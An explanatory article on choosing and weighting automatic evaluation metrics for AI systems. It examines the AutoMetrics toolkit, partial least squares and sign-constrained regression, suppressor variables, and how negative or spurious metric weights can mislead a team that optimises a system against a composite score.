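# Selecting evaluation metrics: what automatic filters miss and what human review adds

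## How an evaluation score is built from many metrics

An evaluation metric for an AI system is a procedure that takes one of the system's outputs and returns a number. Some metrics are formulas. BLEU, for example, a machine translation metric from 2002, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Other metrics are themselves models. Teams that build chatbots, travel planners or writing tools want a number they can use in place of people's judgments of the output. No single metric does that well across tasks, so teams compute several, give each a weight and add up the results. Software can now propose the metrics, fit the weights and discard metrics that look wrong. It is harder to say how much a person still needs to check.

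The metrics have to match human labels. A label may be a rating from 1 to 5, a thumbs up or down, or a piece of behaviour, such as a programmer accepting a suggested edit. Labels are an imperfect stand-in for the target, which is the actual quality the team wants to improve, such as that of a product description or a travel plan. For example, a hurried rater can approve a fluent description that gets the product wrong.

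Labels are also often scarce for prototypes and research projects, and they arrive too slowly for anyone who wants to score a system after every change, according to *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a software toolkit of the same name from Stanford University and American Express. A team could train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score outputs, but that typically takes thousands of labels.

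The common alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score an output on a stated criterion. The prompt can be very short. For product descriptions, the plain judge that Ryan and colleagues used for comparison only had to answer whether a response was good (1) or bad (0). The prompt can also include a rubric, a written description of what each score requires. One rubric that AutoMetrics generated, on the use of customer reviews in product descriptions, gives a 1 to a description with no reviews or with fabricated quotes, and a 4 to one with one or two authentic quotes that suit the context. But writing a rubric requires knowing what matters, and a thumbs down comes without a reason, so the team often has to discover the criteria as well as score outputs on them.

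The score is a weighted sum of several metrics because even a well-established metric tends to cover one side of quality. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) gives the example of BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. On summaries, one variant assesses consistency well but coherence poorly, while another assesses relevance well but consistency poorly.

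One AutoMetrics run on product descriptions ended with these five metrics:

| Metric | Weight |
|---|---|
| Formatting compliance | 0.1144 |
| LLM judge that works from rated examples | 0.1022 |
| Strength of the call to action | 0.0752 |
| Use of customer reviews (the rubric above) | 0.0747 |
| Avoidance of the product's weaknesses | 0.0653 |

A candidate metric is any automatic measure that a team considers before selection. Each metric enters the score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an output lies above or below the average. A metric's weight is its regression coefficient, and the selected metrics with their weights make up the metric set. The composite score is the weighted sum of the z-scores. For example, being one standard deviation above average on formatting adds 0.1144 to a description's predicted label, where 0 is a thumbs down and 1 is a thumbs up.

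### Predicting ratings and changing a system

A team can use a composite score to predict how raters would judge existing outputs when nobody has time to rate them all. For this purpose, the metrics only need to correlate with the ratings. If formatting goes along with approval, for example, it can help predict ratings whether or not it causes the approval.

The same team can also use the score to change the system, by rewriting its prompt or training the model until the score goes up. It then matters why a metric correlates with approval. Suppose the rated descriptions came from two versions of a product writer, and the better version also happened to end every description with "Order now". The call-to-action metric will predict approval as long as the outputs come from those two versions. But instructing the weaker version to add "Order now" raises the metric without improving the rest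 of the copy.

A metric like that is spurious because it correlates with the human labels in the data without measuring the target, so raising it may not raise the target. The pattern behind it in this example is a dataset artefact, which is peculiar to the examples the team collected. Spurious metrics can also arise by chance. If 60 candidate metrics were unrelated to quality, about three would still correlate with the labels at the usual 5% significance level, and a procedure that picks the metrics with the strongest correlations would tend to pick those.

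### The AutoMetrics pipeline

AutoMetrics automates the whole route from a task description and a small set of labels to a finished metric set. It starts by generating metrics. An LLM receives some outputs with high labels and some with low ones, and lists "axes of variation" that might explain the difference. By default this stage yields 17 metrics:

- ten single-criterion judges, each of which scores one axis from 1 to 5;
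- five rubric judges, for which the LLM also writes out what each score from 1 to 5 should contain;
- one example-based judge, whose prompt contains outputs that people have rated (the software tries five random selections of examples and keeps the one whose scores come closest to the human labels);
- one prompt-optimised judge, for which a separate program rewrites the instructions.

The same training labels are therefore used twice, first to suggest the criteria and later to determine their weights. If the good and bad examples happen to differ in some irrelevant way, the LLM may well turn that difference into a criterion, which will then predict the labels in the regression.

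The next step is retrieving metrics suited to the task. Ryan and colleagues assembled a bank of 48 existing metrics from the research literature, 29 of which need a reference text. Running all of them on every task would take too much computing power; the largest reward model in the bank uses about 130 gigabytes of graphics memory. Each metric, existing or generated, therefore has a card that documents its purpose, workings and known limitations. A search model ranks the cards by how well they match a description of the task, and an LLM then selects up to 30 metrics. When the user supplies fewer than 80 labels, the software uses only generated metrics.

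The candidate metrics then go into a regression. Ordinary regression works poorly here because there may be more metrics than labels, in which case infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. The metrics also overlap. For example, scores from a clarity judge and a readability judge will mostly agree. Ryan and colleagues therefore chose partial least squares (PLS). Let *X* be the table of metric scores, with one row per output and one column per metric, and let *y* be the list of human labels. PLS with a single component finds the weights *w*, whose squares must sum to 1, that maximize the squared covariance between the weighted sum *t* = *Xw* and *y*. It then predicts the labels as β*t*, where β is the constant *t*ᵀ*y* / *t*ᵀ*t*.

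PLS gives each metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the labels, so three metrics with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 get weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Two near-duplicates get nearly the same weight, whereas ordinary regression might give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. However, PLS weights do not account for what a metric adds once the others are included.

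AutoMetrics fits this regression twice. It first fits all the candidate metrics and ranks them by the absolute size of their weights. It then refits the regression with only the top five, which gives them new weights. In trials with 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 metrics, the best number varied by task. Five was a compromise that took little compute and still gave fairly steady results.

Because the ranking ignores the sign, a metric with a strongly negative weight can reach the top five. The sign filter removes LLM-generated metrics whose fitted weight is negative. These metrics are supposed to go up when quality goes up, so a negative weight means that something has gone wrong. AutoMetrics does not apply the filter to existing metrics. Ryan and colleagues give the example of length, which can properly count against a text when the quality of interest is conciseness. The filter can leave fewer than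 five metrics, as it did when a run for an airline assistant ended with three. Because it checks only the sign of the weight, it does not remove spurious metrics with positive weights.

The exemption applies to a minority of the metrics AutoMetrics recommends. Across 25 runs with one language model (five runs for each of five tasks), 103 of the 125 recommended metrics were LLM-generated. Of the other 22, 20 were reward models.

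The last stage produces a report that lists the metrics with their descriptions, weights and correlation with the labels. It includes a warning when the correlation is not statistically significant (*p* > 0.05). Users can also read the reasoning that each LLM judge produced along with its score. They can therefore inspect the metric set and object to parts of it, whereas a fine-tuned model that returns a single number provides no comparable detail.

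### MetaMetrics and bounded weights

Fitting weights to human ratings is older than AutoMetrics. Winata and colleagues did it using only existing metrics, for summaries, translations, answers to questions, image captions and chatbot responses. They first clip each metric to its valid range, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and flip it if a higher number means a worse output, so that higher is always better. They then offer two fitting methods. Bayesian optimisation searches for the weighted sum that agrees best with the ratings, using the results from earlier sets of weights to choose the next set to try. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees on the metric scores instead of giving each metric a weight.

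For the translation version, *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly that every weight must lie between 0 and 1. This sign constraint acts during fitting, whereas a sign filter acts afterwards. A metric that does not help gets a weight of zero. Of nine candidates that compare a translation with a reference, three kept a weight above zero: MetricX-23-XXL at 1.0000, XCOMET-XL at 0.2733 and COMET at 0.2055. Two smaller versions of MetricX-23 got zero even though both correlated well with the human scores, presumably because they added little to the largest version. So a zero under this method need not mean that a metric is bad. A positive weight is no better proof that a metric measures quality than it is in AutoMetrics, because the constraint and the filter both rely on correlations in the data.

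How much fitted weights help depends on the task. In the translation tests of Winata and colleagues, fitting made almost no difference. Equal weights gave an average correlation of 0.824 with human judgement, compared with 0.819 for Bayesian optimisation and 0.825 for XGBoost. On question answering, equal weights reached 0.449 and the two fitting methods reached 0.512 and 0.536. These fits also used far more data than a prototype could supply, including about 150,000 human scores for translation.

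### How closely the composite scores follow people's ratings

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five datasets that already contained human labels:

- SimpEval: 360 sentence simplifications with ratings from 1 to 100.
- HelpSteer2: 20,324 chatbot responses with ratings for helpfulness.
- EvalGen: 100 product descriptions with a thumbs up or down.
- RealHumanEval: 5,204 code suggestions that programmers accepted or rejected.
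- Co-Gym: 72 travel plans with ratings from 1 to 5.

The bank contains metrics that researchers designed for simplification and dialogue, and none for the other three tasks.

The measure of success is Kendall's tau, the share of output pairs that the score and the people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. It ranges from 1 (identical rankings) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed rankings). Without ties, a tau of 0.38 would mean that the score and the people rank 69% of pairs in the same order.

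For comparison, Ryan and colleagues ran the single best metric from their bank, as well as the XGBoost version of MetaMetrics, a plain LLM judge and a small language model that they fine-tuned on the labels. They also ran DnA-Eval, in which an LLM names and weights three dimensions of quality, then scores each one. They ran the methods that need an LLM with two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, and averaged the results over five runs. The table omits the fine-tuned model, which scored below 0.08 on everything except travel plans, where it scored 0.223.

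| Method | Simplification | Chatbot | Product descriptions | Code | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| MetaMetrics (XGBoost) | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.069 | 0.199 |
| DnA-Eval, GPT-4o-mini | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.185 |
| AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
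| LLM judge, Qwen3-32B | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| DnA-Eval, Qwen3-32B | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.353 |
| AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest average on each of the five tasks, though some of its leads are small. On simplification it scored 0.316 ± 0.02 against 0.294 ± 0.04 for the plain judge, and on travel plans 0.365 ± 0.08 against 0.353 ± 0.25 for DnA-Eval (the margins are 95% confidence intervals over the five runs). Its largest absolute lead over an LLM judge with this model is on code, where the judge did barely better than chance and the closest competitor was the best existing metric, at 0.138.

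AutoMetrics performs less consistently with GPT-4o-mini. It leads on three tasks, falls slightly short of the best existing metric on chatbot responses, and fails on travel plans, where its tau is −0.034 ± 0.17. Its travel-plan scores therefore have no detectable relationship to which plans people preferred, while asking the same model for a rating gave a tau of 0.199 ± 0.13. The travel data left only 37 examples for training. Ryan and colleagues write that AutoMetrics is consistently the best option whatever the dataset or model, which is inconsistent with the results in their own table. Their headline figure is a 33.4% improvement over the LLM judge on product descriptions, but the table lists 0.382 for AutoMetrics and 0.272 for the judge, an improvement of about 40%.

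The MetaMetrics row comes from XGBoost, which uses decision trees and has no linear weights to constrain. Decision trees do poorly with only a few dozen training examples, so the row's negative numbers on product descriptions and travel plans give little indication of how non-negative linear weights would have done on the same data.

Ryan and colleagues tested how many labels AutoMetrics needs by varying the size of the training set from 5 to 160 for simplification and from 5 to 640 for chatbot responses and code. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels in all three cases. Below that, results varied widely between runs.

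Beyond about 80 labels, more labels of the same kind stop improving the composite score's correlation with held-out labels. But 80 labels are not many for judging whether each metric in the set is useful. By the standard formula for data without ties, a single metric needs a tau of roughly 0.15 at that sample size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On the code task, the single-criterion judges that AutoMetrics generated with Qwen3-32B averaged 0.115, and a metric that truly has that strength is hard to distinguish from one that correlates by chance with only 80 labels.

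### The claim about human oversight

Ryan and colleagues conclude by telling practitioners that human oversight "remains essential" because domain experts can help remove spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses. A domain expert is someone who knows the work, such as a copywriter for product descriptions or a travel agent for itineraries.

The first half of that argument is logically sound, because a filter that checks only the sign of a weight cannot catch a spurious metric whose weight is positive. The claim that experts can catch it is empirical, and Ryan and colleagues base it on their own judgement from building the system and looking at its output. They report no experiment in which experts reviewed a metric set, so they have no data on how many spurious metrics experts found, how many good ones they mistakenly removed, or how the review affected the composite score. They also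 state that they did no formal user study, though they received positive feedback in informal tests with AI developers. The user study would have examined whether practitioners take up the tool, so it would not have settled whether reviewers can tell a spurious metric from a sound one.

In the paper's one small exercise with an outside annotator, a colleague who hadn't worked on the project rated 150 sentence simplifications, some of which the researchers had deliberately made worse, to confirm that a human reader could see the damage. The annotator never saw a list of metrics. Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics scores to improve the airline assistant, with good results, but they didn't compare this with a run in which an expert had pruned the metrics first. The advice may well be right, but for now it is an experienced team's opinion.

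## Applying a sign filter and reading negative weights

Whether to delete a metric for having a negative weight depends on why the weight is negative. The metric's scale may run backwards, in which case the filter removes a good metric. The weight may also be correcting a fault in another metric. The same data can also give a metric a positive weight under one fitting method and a negative weight under another.

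### The sign under three fitting methods

The one-component PLS in AutoMetrics weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with the labels. The reason is that the covariance it maximises is proportional to the dot product of *w* with the vector *X*ᵀ*y*, and a dot product with a fixed vector is largest when the two point the same way. So *w* is simply *X*ᵀ*y* scaled to length 1. Each entry of *X*ᵀ*y* multiplies one metric's z-scores by the labels and adds up the results, which gives that metric's correlation with the labels times a constant that is the same for every metric. (The vector −*w* gives the same squared covariance, but β then turns negative too, and the final weights come out the same.)

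The sign of a weight is therefore the sign of the metric's simple correlation with the labels, regardless of the other metrics. When AutoMetrics refits on the top five metrics, all five weights change by the same factor and no sign can change.

AutoMetrics could instead run its sign filter before ranking the metrics. In Ryan and colleagues' airline run, two of the top five metrics had negative weights, and the filter removed them. Filtering first would have replaced them with the next-strongest metrics with positive weights, although these weaker metrics might not have improved the composite score.

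Ordinary least squares works differently. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error, so each weight describes what happens when one metric changes and the others stay the same. Suppose a clarity judge (metric 1) has a correlation of 0.5 with the labels, a readability judge (metric 2) has a correlation of 0.3, and the two judges have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The formulas for two standardised variables appear in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* by Nickerson and Brown (2019):

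*b*₁ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²) = (0.5 − 0.24) / 0.36 = 0.72

*b*₂ = (*r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²) = (0.3 − 0.40) / 0.36 = −0.28

Readability gets a negative weight even though more readable outputs get better ratings. The denominator is always positive, so the weight is negative whenever *r*₂ is smaller than *r*₁₂ times *r*₁. That product, 0.4 here, is the correlation readability would have with the labels if it were related to them only through clarity. The actual correlation is 0.3, so among equally clear outputs, the more readable ones get slightly lower ratings.

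A metric that correlates negatively with the labels can also get a positive weight. If readability had a correlation of −0.1 with the labels and −0.6 with clarity, least squares would give it a weight of +0.31.

Non-negative least squares minimises the same squared error but keeps every weight at or above zero. In the example, it sets readability's weight to zero and refits clarity's weight to 0.5. Readability's covariance with the error that remains after fitting clarity is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, so giving readability a positive weight would make the predictions worse.

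| Method | Clarity | Readability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-component PLS | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.199 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.72 | −0.28 | 0.278 |
| Non-negative least squares | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Least squares, readability deleted, no refit | 0.72 | – | 0.201 |

Dropping readability and refitting lowers the explained variance only slightly, from 0.278 to 0.250. Without refitting, it falls further, because 0.72 was the right weight for clarity only while readability offset it. PLS does worst in this example because it gives a positive weight to a metric that adds nothing useful to clarity, so it predicts the labels less well than clarity alone. However, PLS doesn't have to estimate how the metrics overlap, which is hard to do with few labels.

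With three or more metrics, deleting every metric with a negative weight at once can remove one that should stay. Suppose metrics A, B and C have correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 with the labels, A has a correlation of 0.3 with B and 0.9 with C, and B and C are uncorrelated. Least squares gives them weights of 0.80, −0.04 and −0.32, so the filter deletes B and C and leaves only A. Non-negative least squares gives A 0.48, B 0.05 and C zero, because B's weight was negative only when C was in the regression. Keeping B barely raises R² here (0.253 against 0.250), but the example shows why it is safer to delete one metric at a time and refit after each deletion.

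A sign constraint can also make the fit more stable. If all the metrics correlate positively with one another, non-negative weights cannot cancel out, so the fit cannot use large opposing weights to match noise in the labels. Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, proved that under this condition and some others the method works even with more variables than observations. The bound on the error in the weights grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of variables. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) shows that for some kinds of data the method behaves much like one with an explicit penalty on large weights, even though it has no safeguard against overfitting other than the sign constraint.

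Quality metrics tend to correlate positively, so the condition is plausible for them, but both papers also assume the true weights are non-negative. One of Meinshausen's examples is a water network, where a pipe can lose water but not create it. No comparable constraint guarantees that every evaluation metric should count in favour of an output, so the signs have to come from prior knowledge or an initial estimate.

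### Causes of a negative weight

Economists have long encountered regression weights with unexpected signs. Kennedy (2005) collected 40 examples in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* and treated each as a reason to look for a fault in the theory, data, interpretation or estimation. Several of these examples also apply to evaluation metrics.

The easiest cause to fix is a reversed scale. In one of Kennedy's examples, a regression of consumer spending on consumer confidence gave confidence a negative weight because low numbers on that measure meant high confidence. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which is in the AutoMetrics bank, can be misread in the same way. It estimates the school grade a reader needs, so a higher number means a harder text. One of the generated judges in the simplification run cites this formula as a measure of "ease of reading". That judge's weight was positive,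 so it presumably gave easier texts higher scores.

To check for a reversed scale, a team can score one output that is plainly good and one that is plainly bad. If the bad one gets the higher number, the team can fix the scale by multiplying the metric by −1 and refitting. This recoding doesn't change the predictions under PLS or ordinary least squares, but it matters much more under a sign constraint, because a useful metric with a reversed scale will usually get a weight of zero. Labels can be reversed too. Kennedy reports that economists have spent whole seminars explaining a wrong sign before finding that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. If most of the weights are negative, the labels are worth checking first.

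A metric can also get a negative weight because least squares holds the other metrics constant. For example, a regression of house prices on floor area, number of bathrooms and whether there is a family room can give the family room a negative weight. The weight compares houses with the same floor area, where a family room takes space from the bedrooms or the dining room, so it does not mean that building one lowers the price. An estimate of the effect of adding a 600-square-foot family room has to include the value of the extra 600 square feet.

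The same thing could happen with product descriptions if the metrics included length and the number of product facts. Among descriptions with the same number of facts, longer ones contain more padding, so length could get a negative weight even if longer descriptions did better overall. The sign of this problem is a metric that correlates positively with the labels but has a negative weight. Kennedy and a co-author ran into it in a study of racehorse auctions, where a young horse sold for more if its mother had won more money but for less if she had won more races. For a given amount of prize money, more wins meant less money per win. Replacing the two variables with earnings per win made the result easier to interpret, and facts per hundred words could do the same for product descriptions.

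One-component PLS has the opposite weakness, since it holds nothing constant. Nickerson and Brown retell a study of kidney-stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet open surgery did better on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). It looked worse overall because surgeons used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Similarly, an assistant may ask more clarifying questions when a request is difficult, and difficult requests get lower ratings. A metric that counts clarifying questions could then correlate negatively with the labels even if the questions help in both easy and hard conversations. Calculating the correlation separately for easy and hard requests checks for this.

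When labels are scarce, negative signs are often due to chance. With 80 labels, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.11, so a metric whose true correlation is 0.1 will come out negative about one time in five. With the 37 training labels in the travel-plan data, this will happen more than one time in four. Overlap between metrics makes ordinary least squares weights even less certain. In the clarity and readability example, 80 labels would give readability's weight of −0.28 a 95% confidence interval from about −0.60 to 0.04, so the data would not be enough to show that the weight is negative.

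Kennedy's example of this problem is a regression of coffee sales on the prices of coffee and tea. The two prices move together, so the regression has trouble separating their effects and may produce a positive coefficient on the coffee price, as if people bought more coffee when its price rose. His remedy is to use the ratio of the prices. For two judges that measure nearly the same thing, the equivalent is to average them or keep only one.

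Repeated outputs can make a dataset look larger than it is. In the airline study, Ryan and colleagues ran an assistant eight times on each of 25 tasks, with settings that allowed little randomness. The resulting 200 conversations probably provide far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. Ryan and colleagues suspected that the metrics had begun to reflect the data itself because there were only 25 tasks. They took the two deleted metrics as a sign that both filtering and human oversight matter.

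A single unusual output can also produce a negative weight. In one regression across the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, more doctors were associated with more infant deaths. The District caused this result because it has pockets of extreme poverty and, as the seat of government, many doctors. Removing it from the data corrected the sign.

Small evaluation datasets also contain oddities. One of the "travel plans" in the AutoMetrics data, rated 2 out of 5, is only a question about how many days the user will spend in Yangzhou. A conciseness metric would presumably score it very high. Among 37 outputs, one that lies four standard deviations above average on a metric and two below average on the label contributes −8/37, or −0.22, to the correlation, which is enough to cancel out that of a respectable metric. Refitting without each output in turn will reveal such cases. Kennedy advises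 deleting an unusual observation only if there is a reason other than the sign, and otherwise telling readers how much the result depends on it.

Finally, a sign may be unexpected because the expectation was wrong. AutoMetrics' rubric for customer reviews gives its top score to one or two well-chosen quotations and its lowest to five or more. If most descriptions in a dataset quoted too many customers, a count of quotations would rightly get a negative weight. A plot of the labels against the metric would show whether there is a best range. If there is, distance from that range would be a better metric than the count. Kennedy points out that some unexpected signs have led economists to revise their theories, as when a 1994 study found that a higher minimum wage went along with more employment.

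### Suppressors

A suppressor improves predictions without being informative by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading predicts the disease better once the model subtracts what is usual for the patient's age. Age then gets a weight even though it is unrelated to the disease.

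*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a short algebraic example. Let *x*₁ = *z* + η, where *z* is the quantity to predict and η is irrelevant variation, and let *x*₂ = η. Then *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*, so weights of 1 and −1 give perfect predictions, although *x*₂ alone predicts no better than chance. In an evaluation, *x*₁ could be an LLM judge's score that reflects quality but includes extra credit for length, and *x*₂ could be length. The negative weight on length removes the extra credit.

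This also shows why the size of a weight is a poor guide to importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that, in the same example, the two variables appear from their weights to contribute equally, but only one contains any of the signal.

How much a suppressor helps depends on the correlations. Nickerson and Brown work through several cases in which metric 1 correlates at 0.44 with the outcome and 0.60 with metric 2. The explained variances below follow from their numbers. Metric 1 alone explains 0.19 of the variance in the outcome.

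| Correlation of metric 2 with the outcome | Weight of metric 1 | Weight of metric 2 | Explained variance | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Redundancy |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | 0.24 | Negative suppression |
| 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.30 | Classical suppression |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | 0.53 | Reciprocal suppression |

A metric with no correlation to the labels can raise the explained variance by more than half, yet a sign filter on least-squares weights would delete it. Under one-component PLS, a classical suppressor gets a weight near zero and does not reach the top five, so the filter is never applied to it. A suppressor's weight can also be positive. In the more general model of Wilming and colleagues, this happens when the irrelevant variation in the two variables runs in opposite directions, and a sign filter would then keep the suppressor.

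*Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* lists three benefits that researchers have found in keeping suppressors: more accurate weights for the other variables, better predictions and better theories. These are good reasons to keep a suppressor in a score used only to predict ratings.

If a team wants to optimise a system against the score, the case is less clear. Suppose the judge really does give extra credit for length. Then the negative weight on length is useful, since without it the system could raise its score by padding. But if longer outputs merely happened to impress the judge for some other reason in the labelled data, the same weight would push the system towards outputs that are too short. The team can find out by adding neutral filler to some outputs. If the judge's contribution to the score goes up by about as much as the length penalty takes away,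 the suppressor is doing its job. (A team can also use length as a control variable, which affects the fitted weights but stays out of the composite score.)

### Negative weights in forecast combination

Forecasters face a similar choice when they combine several predictions of the same quantity. Suppose forecasts A and B are both right on average, A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, B's have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the weights must sum to 1, the combined forecast has the smallest expected squared error with weights of 1.24 on A and −0.24 on B. B's weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.67.

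B is subtracted, even though it is an honest forecast, because the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and B tends to miss by more. If A is 102 and B is 103, both are most likely too high, so the best combination is about 101.8, lower than either.

The argument for allowing negative weights is that they use this information, which in the example reduces the error variance by about 5% compared with using A alone. But the benefit depends on a correlation that forecasters have to estimate. If the true correlation were 0.5, the same weights would make the error variance 21% larger than A's. A negative weight can therefore add much more error than it was expected to remove. When data are limited, a ban on negative weights protects against this risk and gives up little accuracy. With plenty of data and a stable relationship between the errors, the ban makes forecasts less accurate.

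An evaluation with 80 labels is closer to the situation where a sign filter is a worthwhile safeguard. Optimising a system against the score strengthens the case for the filter, because changes to the system may also change the correlations that justified the negative weight.

### ParaScoreFree in the simplification score

In AutoMetrics' sentence simplification run, ParaScoreFree is exempt from the sign filter and has a weight of −1.61. The other four metrics are LLM judges with positive weights: audience appropriateness (1.71), conciseness (1.67), readability (1.66) and clarity (1.63). A simplification that is one standard deviation higher on ParaScoreFree gets a predicted rating 1.61 points lower, on a scale that runs up to 100. Since PLS weights are proportional to correlations, ParaScoreFree's correlation with the ratings is negative and 94% as strong as that of the highest-weighted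 judge.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced the metric in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*. It has two parts:

ParaScoreFree = similarity + ω × rewording

Similarity is the BERTScore between the output and the source sentence. Rewording depends on the edit distance between them, divided by the length of the longer text. The rewording term is −1 for an exact copy, rises linearly to 0.35 when this ratio reaches 0.35, and stays there. The constant ω sets how much rewording counts.

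Shen and colleagues added the cap because human scores rose with rewording only up to a point. In one of their examples, a paraphrase at a distance of 0.21 from its source got a human score of 0.4, while two others at 0.53 and 0.79 each got 1.0. A high ParaScoreFree therefore indicates an output that keeps the meaning and changes a fair amount of the wording.

A negative weight on this metric rewards a system for scoring low on it. The system could copy more of the source's wording, but that lowers the rewording term and raises similarity, so whether it helps depends on ω. Copying a complicated sentence would also score badly with the four judges. Losing meaning is easier. Suppose the source is "The committee postponed the vote until March because two members were ill." An output such as "The vote will be later" is short and easy to read, and it is less similar to the source than a faithful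 simplification would be. Every part of the composite score could favour it. Two of the judges' descriptions mention keeping the original intent or core message, which gives some protection, but no metric in the set mainly measures meaning.

The human raters followed a different guide, in which a sentence deserves 100 if it is fully simplified, reads fluently and preserves the core meaning, and about 25 if it loses the meaning. Raters following this guide are unlikely to have wanted less of what ParaScoreFree measures.

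There is still a case for keeping the weight. A simplification has to change its source, so closeness to the source could count against it. Shen and colleagues found evidence of this kind for paraphrases by comparing pairs that were about equally close to the source in meaning but differed in wording, with at least one of each pair within an edit distance of 0.35. On these pairs, all the similarity metrics they tested correlated negatively with human scores. One version of BERTScore had a correlation of −0.42 on English data and −0.35 on Chinese data. A negative weight on similarity would make sense if many of the rated simplifications had barely changed the source.

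However, this evidence supports a negative weight on BERTScore better than one on ParaScoreFree, whose rewording term already penalises near-copies. When Shen and colleagues added exact copies to their English data and gave them a human score of zero, BERTScore's correlation with human scores fell from 0.491 to 0.316, while ParaScoreFree's barely changed (0.492 to 0.496).

It seems more likely that good simplifications leave out minor details, which lowers similarity without harming the core meaning. If so, the negative weight may predict ratings well as long as few outputs leave out too much. Optimisation could easily make a system leave out too much.

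A team could investigate by correlating the ratings with each of the two parts of ParaScoreFree. It could also delete essential information from some good simplifications and score them again. If the composite score goes up, the metric set is unsafe to optimise against, however well it predicts the existing ratings.

The exemption depends on where a metric came from, which is the wrong criterion. Longer text isn't inherently better or worse, so a negative weight on length may be fine. But ParaScoreFree, like the generated judges, was designed to increase with quality. A better rule would apply the filter to every metric with an intended direction, whether a researcher or an LLM wrote it, and exempt only neutral properties such as length.

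### When to recode, drop, keep or investigate

A team can test any negative weight by restating it as an instruction to the system. A negative weight on length becomes "write less", which an expert might endorse for product descriptions. A negative weight on ParaScoreFree becomes "stay closer to the original wording or further from its meaning", which no editor would ask for. If nobody would give the instruction, the metric should stay out of a score the team means to optimise, even if including it improves predictions.

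The other checks determine what to do next, in roughly this order:

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A plainly worse output gets a higher number | Recode: multiply the metric by −1 and refit |
| The sign changes when the team resamples the labels or leaves out one or two outputs | Drop the metric and refit, or collect more labels if there is a strong reason to expect it to matter |
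| The metric has a positive correlation with the labels and nearly duplicates another metric | Drop it or average the two, then refit |
| The metric cancels a fault in another metric, and a test on altered outputs confirms this | Keep both, and remove them together if either has to go |
| The metric measures a neutral property, and experts agree that less of it is better | Keep it |
| The metric should go up with quality, but its correlation with the labels is reliably negative | Investigate, starting with differences between easy and hard cases, and leave it out of optimisation until someone can explain the sign |

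If a score is only meant to predict ratings, the team can keep any negative weight that improves predictions on labels it did not use for fitting. It should not keep adjusting the metrics until every sign looks right. Kennedy warns that this kind of searching will almost certainly fit the model to the peculiarities of one dataset, and that data used to arrive at a model cannot also test it impartially. With 80 labels and 30 candidate metrics, a team can get five positive weights in many ways, so if it has recoded or dropped metrics, it needs fresh labels to find out whether the changes helped.

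## Finding spurious metrics that carry positive weights

A sign filter tests for an association: whether outputs with higher scores on a metric also tend to have better labels. Before optimising a system, a team needs to know whether changing an output to raise its score makes the output better. A rule based only on signs can't establish this, because the "Order now" metric can have a positive sign whether or not the phrase improves the copy.

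Measuring a feature's effect requires changing that feature while holding the others fixed, because a plain correlation can mix up several features that occur together. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for features such as length and jargon in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

A metric with no effect on quality can get a positive weight by chance, because of a quirk in the collected examples, or because something else raises both the metric and quality. Collecting more labels of the same kind fixes only the errors caused by chance.

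### Luck and the number of candidates

A metric that is pure noise, such as a random number attached to each output, will still have a nonzero correlation with the labels in a finite sample, and that correlation is as likely to be positive as negative. A sign filter therefore removes only about half of the noise metrics. Ranking by absolute weight, as AutoMetrics does, makes this worse in one respect, because the noise metrics that reach the top five are the ones with the most extreme correlations.

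How extreme they get depends on the number of candidates and observations. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived the distribution of the largest correlation that unrelated variables produce. For *p* noise metrics that are uncorrelated with one another, and *n* independent observations, their result for the single best metric is approximately

largest |*r*| ≈ max(|*Z*₁|, …, |*Z*ₚ|) / √*n*

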